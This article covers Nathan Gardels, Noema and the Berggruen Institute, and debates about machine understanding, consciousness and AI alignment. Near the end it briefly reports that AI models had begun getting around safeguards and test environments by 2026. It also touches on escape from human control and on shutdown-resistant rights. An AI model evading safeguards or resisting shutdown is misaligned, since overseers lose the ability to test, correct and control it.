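# Nathan Gardels on AI Risk and Governance

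## Who is Nathan Gardels, and what is Noema?

Nathan Gardels (born 1952) is an American journalist and the editor-in-chief of *Noema*, a magazine of long essays and interviews published by the Berggruen Institute. He founded the institute, a Los Angeles think tank, with the investor Nicolas Berggruen in 2010. Since 2023 much of his writing has been about artificial intelligence, including what machine intelligence is, whose values it should follow, who can control it and who will own the wealth it creates. He came to the subject after nearly four decades of editing and interviewing other people, and he writes about it as an editor rather than as an engineer or academic philosopher.

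### From the Quarterly to Noema

According to the Berggruen Institute's *Nathan Gardels*, his fullest official biography, Gardels studied comparative politics, architecture and urban planning at UCLA, then spent four years advising California governor Jerry Brown on public investment, trade and relations with Mexico. From 1983 to 1985 he ran the Institute for National Strategy, a post that took him to research institutes in Moscow, Beijing, Stockholm and Bonn. In 1985 he became editor of New Perspectives Quarterly, a new journal of social and political thought. From 1989 he also edited Global Viewpoint and Nobel Laureates Plus, two Los Angeles Times Syndicate services that supplied commentary to newspapers. The Berggruen Institute credits the services with 35 million readers in 15 languages, which is presumably the combined circulation of the client newspapers, not the readership of any one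 article.

It is not clear when he stopped editing the Quarterly. The Democracy & Culture Foundation dates his editorship from 1985 to 2014. The Berggruen Institute's biography gives a starting date but no end date, and its wording is the same in an older version written when he was already running his next publication. Noema's current author page, *Nathan Gardels*, lists the job among his previous roles without a year. The journal continued after 2014, since Sudoc, the catalogue of French university libraries, dates its run from 1986 to 2019. Gardels took over The WorldPost in 2014, so the foundation's date may reflect only his new job. The evidence that he left the Quarterly that year is weak, and he may well have stayed on for some years afterward.

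The Berggruen Institute ran The WorldPost, an online world affairs publication, first with HuffPost and then, from 2018, with The Washington Post. In the institute's announcement of the second partnership, Gardels complained that the press was turning national again and that "the information age risks becoming the age of non-communication". In June 2020 the institute gave up partnerships and started its own magazine, *Noema*. The launch statement, *Noema I* (2020), explains that the name is Greek for "thinking" or "the object of thought" and lists "what it means to be human in the age of AI and biotech" among the magazine's subjects. The first issue included critics of the technology, with Nicole Rigillo arguing for a right to audit algorithms for bias, and Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk worrying that a misdirected AI ethics would leave the most vulnerable people behind.

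### The institute and its money

The Berggruen Institute grew out of meetings that Berggruen and Gardels held in California after the financial crisis, with scholars, business leaders and former politicians. Its *An institute exploring the ideas we need for our changing world* traces the institute's agenda to worries at the time about economic stress, the failing reputation of Western democracies and the rise of China. The institute now has centers in Los Angeles, Beijing and Venice. It awards a $1 million philosophy prize, arranges exchanges between Chinese leaders and former heads of government, and presses California to share digital wealth through "universal basic capital", an ownership stake in the economy for every citizen. Gardels and Berggruen have written two books together, and the second, *Renovating Democracy*, discusses universal basic capital.

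Almost all the institute's money comes from gifts. ProPublica's *Berggruen Institute*, a digest of its tax filings, shows contributions of $22.0 million out of revenue of $23.7 million in 2023. The digest does not name the donors. The obvious candidate is Nicolas Berggruen, the institute's chairman, whose fortune from property, stocks and hedge funds Monocle puts at about €3 billion. The institute has little in reserve, so it depends on large gifts every year. At the end of 2023 it held assets of $10.5 million, roughly seven months of spending. Lucido Data's *Berggruen Institute* shows revenue falling to $10.8 million in 2024, against expenses of $15.3 million.

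The Berggruen Institute describes Noema as "independently published", but the first masthead named Nicolas Berggruen as the publisher, and the institute's *Nicolas Berggruen* still lists him as co-publisher. The staff may have editorial independence, but they work within an organization that Berggruen, a rich man, chairs and probably pays for.

Gardels is a co-founder of the institute and a senior adviser to it. All ten filings from 2014 to 2023 list him as a director with reported pay of zero, while Kathleen Miles, the executive editor, earned $242,643 in 2023. Gardels therefore edits the magazine and helps govern its owner, so when he writes in favor of a cause such as universal basic capital, he is often promoting the institute's own program.

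### Philosophers in the laboratories

Well before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, the institute was sending philosophers and artists into AI laboratories through a program called Transformations of the Human. Its director was Tobias Rees, a philosopher who had given up an endowed university chair in 2016. As Rees recounted in Quartz's *Why tech companies need to hire philosophers*, Nicolas Berggruen offered him the chance to build a small experimental program a little over a year after he resigned. In spring 2018, Rees began calling AI and biotech researchers to suggest that they have philosophers and artists work beside their engineers. Within about two years he had teams at Google, Facebook and Element AI, and at university laboratories at MIT, Berkeley and Stanford. His researchers also talked regularly with DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. LA Weekly reported ten artists in the first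 group of artist fellows, including Ian Cheng and Stephanie Dinkins.

Rees gave a historical argument for this work. He holds that European thinkers from the 1630s on defined humans as more than nature and other than machines. Intelligence set humans apart from both, because animals had only instinct and machines only mechanism. Once engineers build machines that learn and reason, he argues, this definition fails, and the engineers are remaking the idea of the human whether they mean to or not. Rees wanted them to do it knowingly. However, someone can accept that a machine learns and still deny that it understands anything. The program was also meant to influence the technology itself by feeding its findings "back into the production" of AI and biotech, in the words of the Partnership on AI's *Berggruen Institute*. Rees's article gives no example of a system that was built differently because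 a philosopher was involved.

No one seems to have announced the program's end. Tax data compiled by Granted AI, apparently from the 2023 filing, still list it as a project costing more than $1.5 million, but the institute's current list of incubated programs omits it. The Berggruen Institute's *Neither Human nor Machine* introduces Rees as the founding director. He now runs his own studio. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Tobias Rees on AI's Potential to Explore New Types of Intelligence* also lists him as founder and chairman of tofth.org, which is named after the program's initials, so the program probably continued for a time as a separate body.

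Gardels's part in the program is poorly documented. Rees credits Berggruen and does not mention Gardels. SourceWatch's wiki page *Berggruen Institute on Governance* reproduces a list of the program's advisory board, which included the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, but not Gardels. Gardels was a director of the institute that housed the program. Rees was philosophy and art editor on Noema's first masthead, and Gardels later interviewed him at length in *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*. Gardels brought the program's ideas to readers, but there is no good evidence that he ran or designed it.

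In *Non-Human Words*, Rees (2022) applied those ideas to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. A large language model is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. By predicting one word after another, it can produce an essay, an answer or a computer program. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, for instance, has run on GPT-4 and other large language models. Gardels usually means systems like these when he writes about machine intelligence.

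### How Gardels writes

Gardels usually writes short editorials, publishing one nearly every week. His author page lists fifteen pieces between July 24 and November 6, 2026, most of them published on Fridays. Some are about AI and others about India, China or the weaknesses of consumer democracy. Many start from an essay or interview that Noema has just published. Gardels summarizes the piece, contrasts it with a conflicting one, and draws out a larger theme. According to Noema's own list of its awards, the Los Angeles Press Club gave him second place among current-events columnists in 2026.

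*Noema Celebrates Its Fifth Anniversary* (2025) is a fair example of Gardels's writing. It covers a panel on whether AI makes people more or less human. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that machines which optimize narrow tasks cannot match the range of human experience, and that people who let machines think for them will lose the ability to think for themselves. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who works on AI at Google, argued that AI increases human agency as people and machines come to depend on each other and form a larger intelligence. The journalist Kara Swisher, who moderated, shared Vallor's worry about the companies and said she would rather have Senator Ted Cruz in charge of AI regulation than Elon Musk. Gardels reports all this clearly and with evident interest, then moves on to the new pope's plans for Catholic social teaching without saying who was right. He does write that Vallor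 "pointed out" the limits of machines, which usually implies agreement, but one verb is weak evidence of his view.

Gardels's own views can be hard to identify. He chooses the essays that Noema publishes, so his summaries of them are partly evidence of his taste, but he can admire an argument without believing it, and he often publishes both sides. His paraphrases can run for several sentences without quotation marks, which may make it hard to tell whether he or his guest is speaking. In the long interviews, the guest makes most of the assertions, so readers have to infer Gardels's views from the premises of his questions.

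The letters that introduce Noema's print issues are even harder to attribute. They use "we", and Noema's page *Kathleen Miles* lists several of them among Miles's pieces. The letter for the first issue mentions Gardels in the third person, as someone who compares the present with the Axial Age, the period in the first millennium BCE when the great religions and philosophies took shape. The institute made "A New Axial Age?" the topic of its 2026 essay competition. The best evidence of Gardels's own beliefs is the claims he makes in his own voice, without attributing them to anyone, and repeats in later years when writing about different people.

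### "Dystopia-aware techno-optimists"

The magazine's best-known description of itself, "dystopia-aware techno-optimists", appears in one of those letters, the Berggruen Institute's *Noema V* (2024). The editors quote it from an unnamed reviewer and call it apt. It fits the letter well enough, since they expect great things of AI and biology but fear that commercial competition has already won out over caution.

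The same letter uses two terms that recur throughout Gardels's work, superintelligence and alignment. It lists "superintelligent machines smarter than we are" among the thresholds that humanity is about to cross. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The letter also reports the philosopher Benjamin Bratton's view that people should not align AI too closely with their own limited capabilities. Among AI researchers, alignment means making an AI system act as people intend. Gardels often uses the word more broadly, to mean giving the system a society's values. A machine might do exactly what its user intends and still violate those values.

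Several of the people the letter quotes have ties to the institute. Reid Hoffman, who appears as a "Silicon Valley venture capitalist" comparing AI to the steam engine, is a co-founder of LinkedIn and of the AI company Inflection. The Berggruen Institute's *Reid Hoffman*, a page that seems to date from around 2023, lists him on the boards of both Microsoft and the institute. It is uncertain whether he still has the institute seat. None of the ten tax filings lists him as a director, or Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, or Evan Spiegel of Snap, though SourceWatch's copy of the institute's board list includes all three. The filings may be out of date, as their list of directors barely changes from year to year, or the institute may have used "board" loosely. Hoffman did sit on Noema's editorial board at its launch, as Schmidt had on The WorldPost's. Schmidt and Suleyman, both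 advisers to the Transformations program, are also quoted at length in the 2024 letter, which should have disclosed these connections but mentions none of them.

None of this shows that technology money determines what Noema prints. There are no public figures on how much of it, if any, reaches the institute, and the letter does not simply promote AI. In it, Schmidt argues for strict limits on AI systems that can improve themselves and set their own goals, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari likens AI to an alien invasion coming from California. The ties more plausibly affect whom Noema asks about AI. Gardels presents the magazine's "wide network of relationships in Silicon Valley" as a strength because it lets Noema discuss AI with the people who make it. He has a point, since they know things that outsiders do not. But when Schmidt or Suleyman explains in Noema how dangerous AI is and what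 should be done about it, he is an expert with an interest in the outcome, and readers would do well to read Vallor or Birhane on the same question.

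## Does Gardels think machines can understand?

In *The AI We Empower Will Demand More From Us*, a response to OpenAI's GPT-4, Gardels argues that chatbots use human words without sharing human meanings. He probably wrote the editorial in the second half of March 2023, since he treats GPT-4, released on March 14, as the newest model. He does not rule out a machine that really understands, and writes in the opening lines that generative AI may one day become conscious, "Or not." But he is firm that even the largest language models of the time lacked sense and conscience.

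Gardels argues that a chatbot can say exactly what a person would say and mean nothing by it. It has no stake in whether it tells the truth, because it does not care about the truth or about what anyone thinks of it. He concludes that people have to supply the judgment, and that they will have to ask more of themselves as the machines improve.

### Where the argument comes from

Most of the case against chatbots comes from Browning and LeCun's *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms* (2023), which Noema had published on March 7. Jacob Browning, a philosopher of AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argue that people avoid saying the wrong thing because social norms govern almost every conversation, from ordering in a restaurant to a first date. People enforce these norms through anger, gossip and shame, and someone who tells one lie may lose everyone's trust. A language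 model predicts likely words, and although human raters push it toward acceptable answers, it has no reputation to protect. It may follow the norms until someone changes the prompt, and then produce a conspiracy theory or a racist tirade.

Browning and LeCun weaken this argument when they also write that people trust a speaker because of a history of reliable and respectful behavior, without examining the speaker's brain. A chatbot could build such a history without feeling any shame, much as an altimeter does. The bad record of the chatbots of early 2023 was a good reason to distrust them, but a better record would have removed that reason even if they still had no feelings.

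Gardels quotes the essay at length without objection, but he changes the emphasis. "Nihilistic machines" is his own phrase, and it doesn't quite fit, since a nihilist believes that nothing matters and, on Browning and LeCun's account, a chatbot has no beliefs. He grants that GPT-4 is eloquent but leaves out their concession that chatbots are "plenty smart". He also praises a Noema essay by Reuben Cohn-Gordon for showing that advanced AI "utterly lacks contextual understanding". Browning and LeCun had written the year before that language models work by picking up context, so his sources agree that the machines lack something but disagree about what it is.

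The remedy comes from Reid Hoffman, whom Gardels identifies as a member of the institute's board. In *Impromptu*, a book written with GPT-4, Hoffman argues that, paradoxically, people will need to demand more of themselves as language models improve and require less of them. Gardels evidently took his title from this line. He is most taken with a passage in which Hoffman gave GPT-4 some of Thoreau's reflections and asked what people would gain and lose in a world dominated by AI. GPT-4 produced a lament by someone whom machines have freed from toil, disease and war but left without a purpose. The lament is well written, but it is awkward in an editorial about machines that do not mean what they say, because it can move readers and teach them something even if nobody meant it.

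Gardels's own contribution is to combine Browning and LeCun's diagnosis with Hoffman's remedy. If machines have no conscience, someone else must have one, but that doesn't mean people will be able to guide machines more capable than themselves. Gardels answers the fear that AI will become the master with human vigilance, but he doesn't explain how that vigilance would work.

In the editorial, Gardels does not mention the best-known reaction to GPT-4, the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter drew wide attention only at the end of the month, perhaps after he had finished writing. He asks people to be vigilant while they empower AI, which differs from the letter's request but is not enough to show that he opposed a pause. He did comment on a pause by AI companies in 2026.

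### Was general intelligence already here?

Browning and LeCun had argued earlier, in *AI and the limits of language* (2022), that language carries only a small part of human knowledge. Sentences are good at describing distinct objects and their relations but bad at conveying how to surf a wave. People understand sentences because they already know the world from living in it, so they thought a system that learns from words alone would have a shallow understanding, like a mirror that can reflect almost anything but is only a centimeter thick. As evidence, they wrote that language models could explain long division without being able to do it, and had an attention span of roughly a paragraph. They said that further training on language would never bring such a system close to human intelligence.

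A year later Noema published the opposite view in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford. They argued that language models had achieved the most important part of artificial general intelligence (AGI), its generality. Older AI programs each did one thing, such as diagnosing bacterial infections (MYCIN) or playing chess (Deep Blue). Language models can deal with almost any topic in dozens of languages and attempt tasks they first encounter in a user's request. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare them to the ENIAC of 1945, which was slow and unreliable but was still the first general-purpose electronic computer. They also object to critics who insist that an intelligent machine must work in a particular way, such as by manipulating logical symbols. In their view, passing a well-constructed test is enough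 to answer such critics, and anyone who finds the test too easy should write a harder one.

The weak point is the definition of AGI. *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023) describes AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and attempting most tasks passably is a much lower standard. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that the models of 2023 invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. Within about a week, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), which placed the announcement in a long line of breathless predictions, beginning with Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in one summer. If AGI means human-level performance at most tasks, Marcus was right about 2023. The claim has since become much easier to defend. Four scholars at UC San Diego argue in a comment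 for Nature that AGI has arrived, as Erika Johnson reports for the University of California.

### What the mathematics of 2026 changed

Most of the old claims about what language models cannot do are now out of date. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, as computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. A system that could only keep track of a paragraph at a time could not have done this, and neither could one that only repeated its training text, because nobody had written the proofs before.

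Browning and LeCun can defend part of their theory. They were writing about systems that learn from language alone, and developers have since added images, sound and practice on problems with checkable answers. Mathematics also suits a language model, since by their own account language excels at abstract relations. But the theory is then much less interesting than it was in 2022, because it no longer describes the systems people use. LeCun had not softened his view by April 2026, when he said in a lecture that language models fool people into thinking they are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). That claim is hard to maintain after the autumn's proofs, at least if being smart means solving hard problems.

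The proofs still do not settle whether machines mean or care about anything. A proof's validity does not depend on what it was like to produce it. Proof-checking software can confirm every step, and nobody supposes that the software understands mathematics. Someone might say that a system understands an idea if it can use the idea correctly in new cases, and the proofs are about as good evidence of this as anyone could ask for. But in 2023 Gardels wanted more than this kind of understanding. He wanted a speaker who means what it says and stands behind it. A mathematician who publishes a false proof feels embarrassed and withdraws it. A model can write a good apology too, but the apology would not show that the mistake mattered to it.

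The proofs also don't rule out that machines care. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out that nobody knows how to measure consciousness in a machine, and that people who ask a chatbot whether it is conscious tend to accept whichever answer they already believed. They recommend treating intelligence and consciousness as separate questions. That advice has held up better than their claim about AGI in 2023, since someone can now accept that machines are highly intelligent without knowing whether they feel anything.

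### Superhuman and conscious machines

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Shannon Vallor (2024) says that even the word "superhuman" concedes too much. She describes asking Yoshua Bengio at a conference how a machine without empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Bengio thinks such a machine will beat people at a vast array of tasks. Vallor replies that this treats a human being as a versatile machine for completing tasks. She points out that nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning people. A forklift can lift heavy things as Superman does, but she thinks Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more so. She fears that people who use the word will come to rate themselves by their output, as industrial employers have long encouraged them to do.

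This is a good argument about what to value, and no theorem could refute it, but it has less to do with danger. Bengio would have just as much to worry about if he gave up the word "superhuman", since a machine's power to escape human control depends on the tasks it can perform, whether or not it can feel grief. Vallor agrees that powerful and unreliable systems need much better governance. But her description of ChatGPT as a mindless remixer of culture is badly out of date, and she asserts with little argument that an AI tool is "dark inside". Noema (2026) still included the essay on its AI reading list in September.

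Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, does give an argument. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) grants that AI systems are arguably already intelligent and asks whether they could ever be conscious. In a summary on the Berggruen Institute's page *Anil Seth*, he says that people are biased toward seeing minds in machines, and that the usual case for conscious AI mistakes the metaphor of the brain as a computer for a fact. If the brain is not a computer, there is less reason to think that the right program would produce experience. Consciousness may instead be a property of living things. Seth thinks a mistake in either direction would be harmful, because conscious machines might suffer, while machines that only seem conscious could exploit people's sympathy or be given rights that prevent anyone from switching them off.

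Seth's doubts about computation are stronger than his case that consciousness depends on life. Everything that people confidently regard as conscious is alive, but these creatures also share brains and a long evolutionary history, so the pattern alone cannot show that life is what matters. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a scholarly version of the argument, Seth says that he does not mean to prove a conscious artifact impossible, and that life need not be carbon-based. His argument then depends heavily on what counts as alive. In *A New Form Of Life*, Haseltine (2026) argued in Noema eight months later that AI is alive by any working definition from biology. Seth could accept such a definition and reply that AI still lacks whatever in living bodies produces experience, but there is no general agreement yet on what that is.

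In *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, Gardels (2026) called Seth's essay "rigorous and compelling". He contrasted it with Agüera y Arcas and Manyika's *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, which holds that life is itself computational. Seth had just won the essay prize of the institute Gardels co-founded, so some praise was to be expected. The headline is better evidence of Gardels's view, because it states as a rule what Seth called only "more likely". It suggests that Gardels, nearly three years after GPT-4, still doubted that computation alone could make a machine conscious.

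### From tools to symbiosis

Gardels had since changed his mind about tools, or at least had begun to ask a different question. In *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, a February 2025 interview with Tobias Rees, he asks whether deep-learning systems are agents with a degree of autonomy. Rees says they are. He argues that earlier machines could do only what engineers' rules allowed, while deep-learning systems learn for themselves and handle situations they have never met. He concludes that a thing can have agency without being alive or having an inner life. He adds that if a student found the principles behind some data and used them to answer new questions, people would call that understanding.

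This is understanding in the sense of correct use, so Rees contradicts Browning and LeCun less than he seems to. He agrees that AI lacks a human inner life, and says it cannot be smart on his behalf because he still has to have his own insights and live by them. He hopes instead to combine human and machine intelligence. During training, a language model builds a map of the relations between words, in far more dimensions than anyone can picture, and Rees imagines people exploring such maps to reach thoughts that no brain could produce alone. Belshaw, in *Philosophically discontinuous times?*, dismissed the interview as "bollocks" and advised readers to follow the money, noting that Rees is a visiting fellow at Google and a former editor of Noema. The ties are real, but they do not refute Rees. A bigger problem for him is that nobody has yet had one of these new thoughts.

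Gardels sometimes credits machines with more than Rees does. He assumes that AI has reached a new level of "symbolic competence", which Rees doubts. He also suggests that backpropagation, which he describes as feeding new information through a network, could lead to intention and an inner life. He likens backpropagation to the "reentrant" signaling that the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman thought produced consciousness. But backpropagation is a training method that calculates how much each connection in the network contributed to an error so that the connection can change, whereas Edelman's signals run back and forth in a brain all the time. Rees likes the comparison but does not think that it gives AI an inner life. By the end Gardels is asking how to bring about a symbiosis of people and machines, and he seems sure that it would be good.

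### The next Axial Age

The interview also covered Gardels's old comparison of the present with the Axial Age, which he developed at length in the summer of 2026. Karl Jaspers, the German philosopher who named the period, dated it to between about 800 and 200 BCE, when Confucianism arose in China, the Upanishads and Buddhism in India, prophetic religion among the Hebrews and philosophy in Greece. Jaspers thought people first became conscious of existence as a whole and of their own limits during this period. Gardels follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in crediting much of this change to writing, which let people step back from the stories of their own tribe and think in general terms.

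In *Introducing Noema Issue VII*, Gardels (2026) suggests that AI may do for the present what writing did then. He signed this introduction alone, so it is better evidence of his beliefs than the magazine's earlier letters. He argues that computers can now model the whole Earth, which shows people that they belong to one self-regulating system. He hopes this awareness will extend the Golden Rule to nature and lead to "planetary sapience", a merging of human, machine and Earth intelligences that keeps the biosphere in balance.

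His main example does not support this attractive comparison very well. Climate models mostly solve equations of physics, and scientists understood the basic facts of global warming long before language models existed. Computing has changed how people see the Earth, but AI has played a small part in that so far. Gardels also returns to a "new symbolic competency", the idea that Rees had declined to accept. Jaspers was gloomier. He wrote in 1949 that another great shift was coming and doubted that modern civilization was up to it, as Noema's *Religious Imagination As The Future Unfolds* recounts.

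In the Berggruen Institute's *What Might The Next Axial Age Look Like?* (2026), Gardels presents an objection from Otto Scharmer, a researcher who agrees that the present crisis demands a change of consciousness but thinks AI works against such a change. Scharmer compares AI to industrial farming, which brings high yields at first and ruins the soil later, and warns of an "epistemic monoculture" in which people know the world only through computation. Gardels calls this the key question and leaves it open.

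In the version printed in the Berggruen Institute's *Noema VII* (2026), the essay ends more darkly than it begins. Gardels warns that the technology that reveals humanity's place in nature could also end humanity's power to direct itself. He recalls that James Lovelock, who conceived the Gaia theory of a self-regulating Earth, seemed to foresee a superior intelligence running civilization like a wasp hive. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton's warning that lesser intelligences have rarely escaped domination by greater ones. He concludes that people must secure a role as active participants or lose any real say over their own existence. He made a similar argument in 2023, and he again says little about how people could secure that role.

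### Are people and machines one system?

In *We Are Already Post-Human*, Gardels (2026) starts from the worry that people may lose control of AI and asks what "human" means. He draws on N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who rejects the idea that a person is a self-contained being with rational free will. People have always depended on their surroundings, including the bacteria in their gut, and now they also depend on computers. Hayles uses "distributed cognition" to mean that people and other things share the work of taking in information and deciding what to do. On an airline flight, for example, pilots, controllers and computers each handle part of the information, and none of them could run the flight alone.

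Gardels simplifies Hayles's views a little. He says that for Hayles people are already post-human, but on the podcast *Love & Philosophy* she said that she had viewed the title of her 1999 book, *How We Became Posthuman*, with irony, and called the idea that everyone had already become post-human a "gross simplification". He also uses her term "integrated cognitive framework" to mean being joined to computers, whereas in *When We Became Posthuman*, Damiani's interview with Hayles, it refers to a theory covering the cognitive abilities of all living things.

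Gardels himself adds that this condition puts humanity some way toward the Singularity, which he defines as the full fusion of people and intelligent machines. He also says that such a symbiosis by definition blurs who or what is in control. This second claim is wrong as it stands. People cannot live without gut bacteria, and hospitals cannot work without electricity, but neither dependence blurs who is in control. Control becomes blurred when machines make decisions that people cannot check or reverse, and how often this happens depends on how people build and use the machines.

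The mistake affects whether Gardels is consistent. In 2023 he wanted people with a conscience to guide machines that had none. He can keep that view and still accept distributed cognition, because the parts of a shared system need not be alike. A company uses spreadsheets to make decisions, but only its people can feel guilty about the results. The idea of a connected self was also not new to him, since *The Evolution Of What It Means To Be Human* had already described the human as a node of ever-changing interactions. But he cannot keep his 2023 view if control is blurred by definition, because then no one is left outside the machine to guide it, and even the guides' judgment depends on what the machines show them. The call for active participants in his Axial Age essay suggests that he would rather keep the human guides, in which case he should treat blurred control as a danger that people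 can still do something about.

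## Whose values should AI follow, and who can control it?

In 2023 Gardels wanted people with a conscience to guide machines that had none. But consciences differ, and a machine that follows one society's idea of right and wrong may violate another's. Gardels took up this problem in April 2024 in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, where he argues that no single conception of the good life suits every time, place and people, so nobody can simply align AI with "human values".

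### The Babel essay

Gardels's main example is the contrast between Silicon Valley and China. He thinks Silicon Valley inherits a Western belief in the sovereign individual, and he quotes an early OpenAI mission statement that calls AI "an extension of individual human wills". China, in his account, starts from Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist beliefs about how people depend on each other. He admits the contrast is crude and points out that the West is also divided, citing a complaint by Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral that American models spread values that differ from French ones in "subtle but important ways". Gardels concludes that aligning AI with universal values must above all mean recognizing particular ones.

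His evidence about China is weak. It consists of a 2023 rule from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which says that AI-generated content should embody "core socialist values" and must not subvert state power. Although the rule is good evidence of what the Chinese government wants, it is poor evidence of what Chinese people value, and nothing about it is especially Confucian or Daoist.

Gardels also relies on a conversation with the AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee, who told him that every cultural zone will censor something. Lee said China would censor criticism of the Party, the West would censor speech about race and gender, and the Islamic world would censor blasphemy. But a Chinese company that breaks the censorship rules defies the state, while an American company whose chatbot says something offensive mostly risks bad publicity. It is hard to tell how much of the wording is Lee's. In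 2024 Gardels paraphrased him and mentioned "woke" censorship. *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, from mid-2026, retells the conversation with nearly the same sentences in quotation marks, but without "woke".

In the Babel essay, Gardels calls each zone a *Grossraum*, or "great cultural space". The jurist Carl Schmitt made the term famous in 1939, when he used it to defend a German sphere of influence in Europe. Respecting a zone's values can easily turn into deferring to whoever dominates it, and Gardels does not explain how a Chinese liberal or an Iranian atheist would get a say.

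### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, who heads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, thought Gardels had attacked a straw man, and Gardels printed his objections at length in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell says nobody he knows in alignment research expects to put a single universal set of values into a machine. He thinks trying would be dangerous because the values are so hard to get exactly right and a mistake could be catastrophic.

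Part of the disagreement is over the word "values". Gardels uses it for moral convictions, while in economics and AI "value" roughly means utility, a measure of how much someone wants anything "from pizza to paradise". Russell therefore prefers to talk about preferences. He proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, with billions of separate models if necessary, and that they treat their predictions as uncertain and incomplete. The uncertainty matters for safety because a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them before it does anything drastic.

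Russell also says that moral dilemmas are hard because there are good arguments on both sides, whereas human survival is not a dilemma. Americans and Chinese people can disagree about individual freedom and still agree that they want to survive. Gardels has no answer to this. He opens the Babel essay with the fear that AI will become humanity's master, then spends the rest on cultural differences that have little to do with that fear.

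Russell is less convincing about plurality. He says that a simple utilitarian AI, which maximizes the sum of everyone's utility, "necessarily implements exactly the plurality of values" Gardels describes. If an action affects only Chinese people or only Americans, the machine follows that group's preferences. If it affects both, trade-offs are unavoidable, whoever makes the decision.

A machine that knows what everyone wants still needs a rule for combining those wants, and the choice of rule is itself a dispute about values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy gives 100 million people one unit of utility each and takes five units from each of 10 million people in a smaller culture. The gains total 100 million units and the losses 50 million. A machine that adds up utility would adopt the policy, while one that gives every culture a veto would reject it, even though both have the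 same information.

The veto is not obviously better. If the people in the smaller culture lost only a hundredth of a unit each, their total loss would be 100,000 units against a gain of 100 million, and the veto would still block the policy. But adding up gains and losses has a problem too, because somebody has to decide how big a unit is. If the machine put the loss at eleven units per person instead of five, the total would be minus 10 million and the policy would fail under the same rule. Nobody can measure a Parisian's annoyance and a Tibetan's grief on the same scale. A devout believer may object to the whole calculation, since he doesn't think any amount of other people's pleasure can outweigh a command from God.

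Russell does set a limit. He writes that if someone's religion requires killing you, then by and large your right to life trumps that belief "every time". Summing preferences can't guarantee this, because the total would favor the killing if enough believers wanted it badly enough. So the right to life has to be a separate rule that overrides the sum. This is a good rule, but it is also a universal value, and Gardels had denied that people agree on universal rights. Nearly everyone would accept this one, but they would disagree about which other rights deserve the same protection. The Cyberspace Administration's list would look very different from OpenAI's.

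Russell is right about what alignment researchers are trying to do. But as Gardels argues, their machines will need a rule for settling conflicts, and people will disagree about what that rule should be.

### What Gardels asked Eric Schmidt

Someone has to make AI companies follow whatever rules are chosen. Gardels questioned Eric Schmidt about this in a May 2024 interview, *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*. Schmidt expected AI agents to start working together within about five years, perhaps in a language of their own. He said the limit would come when people no longer understood what the agents were doing, and wondered whether people should then unplug the computer. Gardels asked whether governments needed to regulate before that point. Schmidt replied that governments were mostly doing the right thing by setting up institutes to test the models. He thought well-run Western companies would be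 fine because they worry about liability. He was more concerned about open models that anyone can download, including people in Iran or North Korea.

Gardels was right to press him, because the threat of lawsuits did not prevent AI models from finding ways around safeguards and test environments. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang write in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that models had begun to do this by September 2026.

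Gardels also asked whether Schmidt trusted companies to be transparent when governments and civil society have far less money and talent. Schmidt answered, "Always trust, but verify." He wanted private firms to do the verifying. He thought people could not manage it alone and expected AI systems to check other AI systems, but he did not explain how anyone would check the firms or systems doing this work.

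Gardels then brought up China. As chairman of a national commission on AI, Schmidt had argued that the United States must go all out to stay ahead, yet he had also gone to Beijing with Henry Kissinger to promote cooperation. Schmidt thought a treaty would be very difficult, and suggested a "no-surprise rule" under which a country must tell the other side when it starts training something completely new at the frontier. Gardels compared this to Open Skies, which he described as a Cold War arrangement that made nuclear deployments visible. Schmidt agreed, and added that nuclear powers already track each other's missile launches.

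The comparison has problems. President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies in 1955, but the Soviet Union refused, and the treaty of that name wasn't signed until 1992, after the Cold War had ended. A bigger problem is that satellites can detect an unannounced missile launch, but they can't show whether the chips in a data center are training a dangerous new model or running an old one for customers. A no-surprise rule for AI would therefore need inspectors or a great deal of trust.

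China now trails the United States in AI by months, down from the two years or so that Schmidt estimated. In mid-2026 Gardels called the race "neck and neck" and quoted President Trump's adviser David Sacks as saying that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai was as good as anything then available from OpenAI or Anthropic. That slightly overstates China's position, since Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, says in the same article that the best closed American models are still ahead. In August, Bloomberg reported that the American lead was narrowing rapidly, in a story listed by the Hoover Institution (2026).

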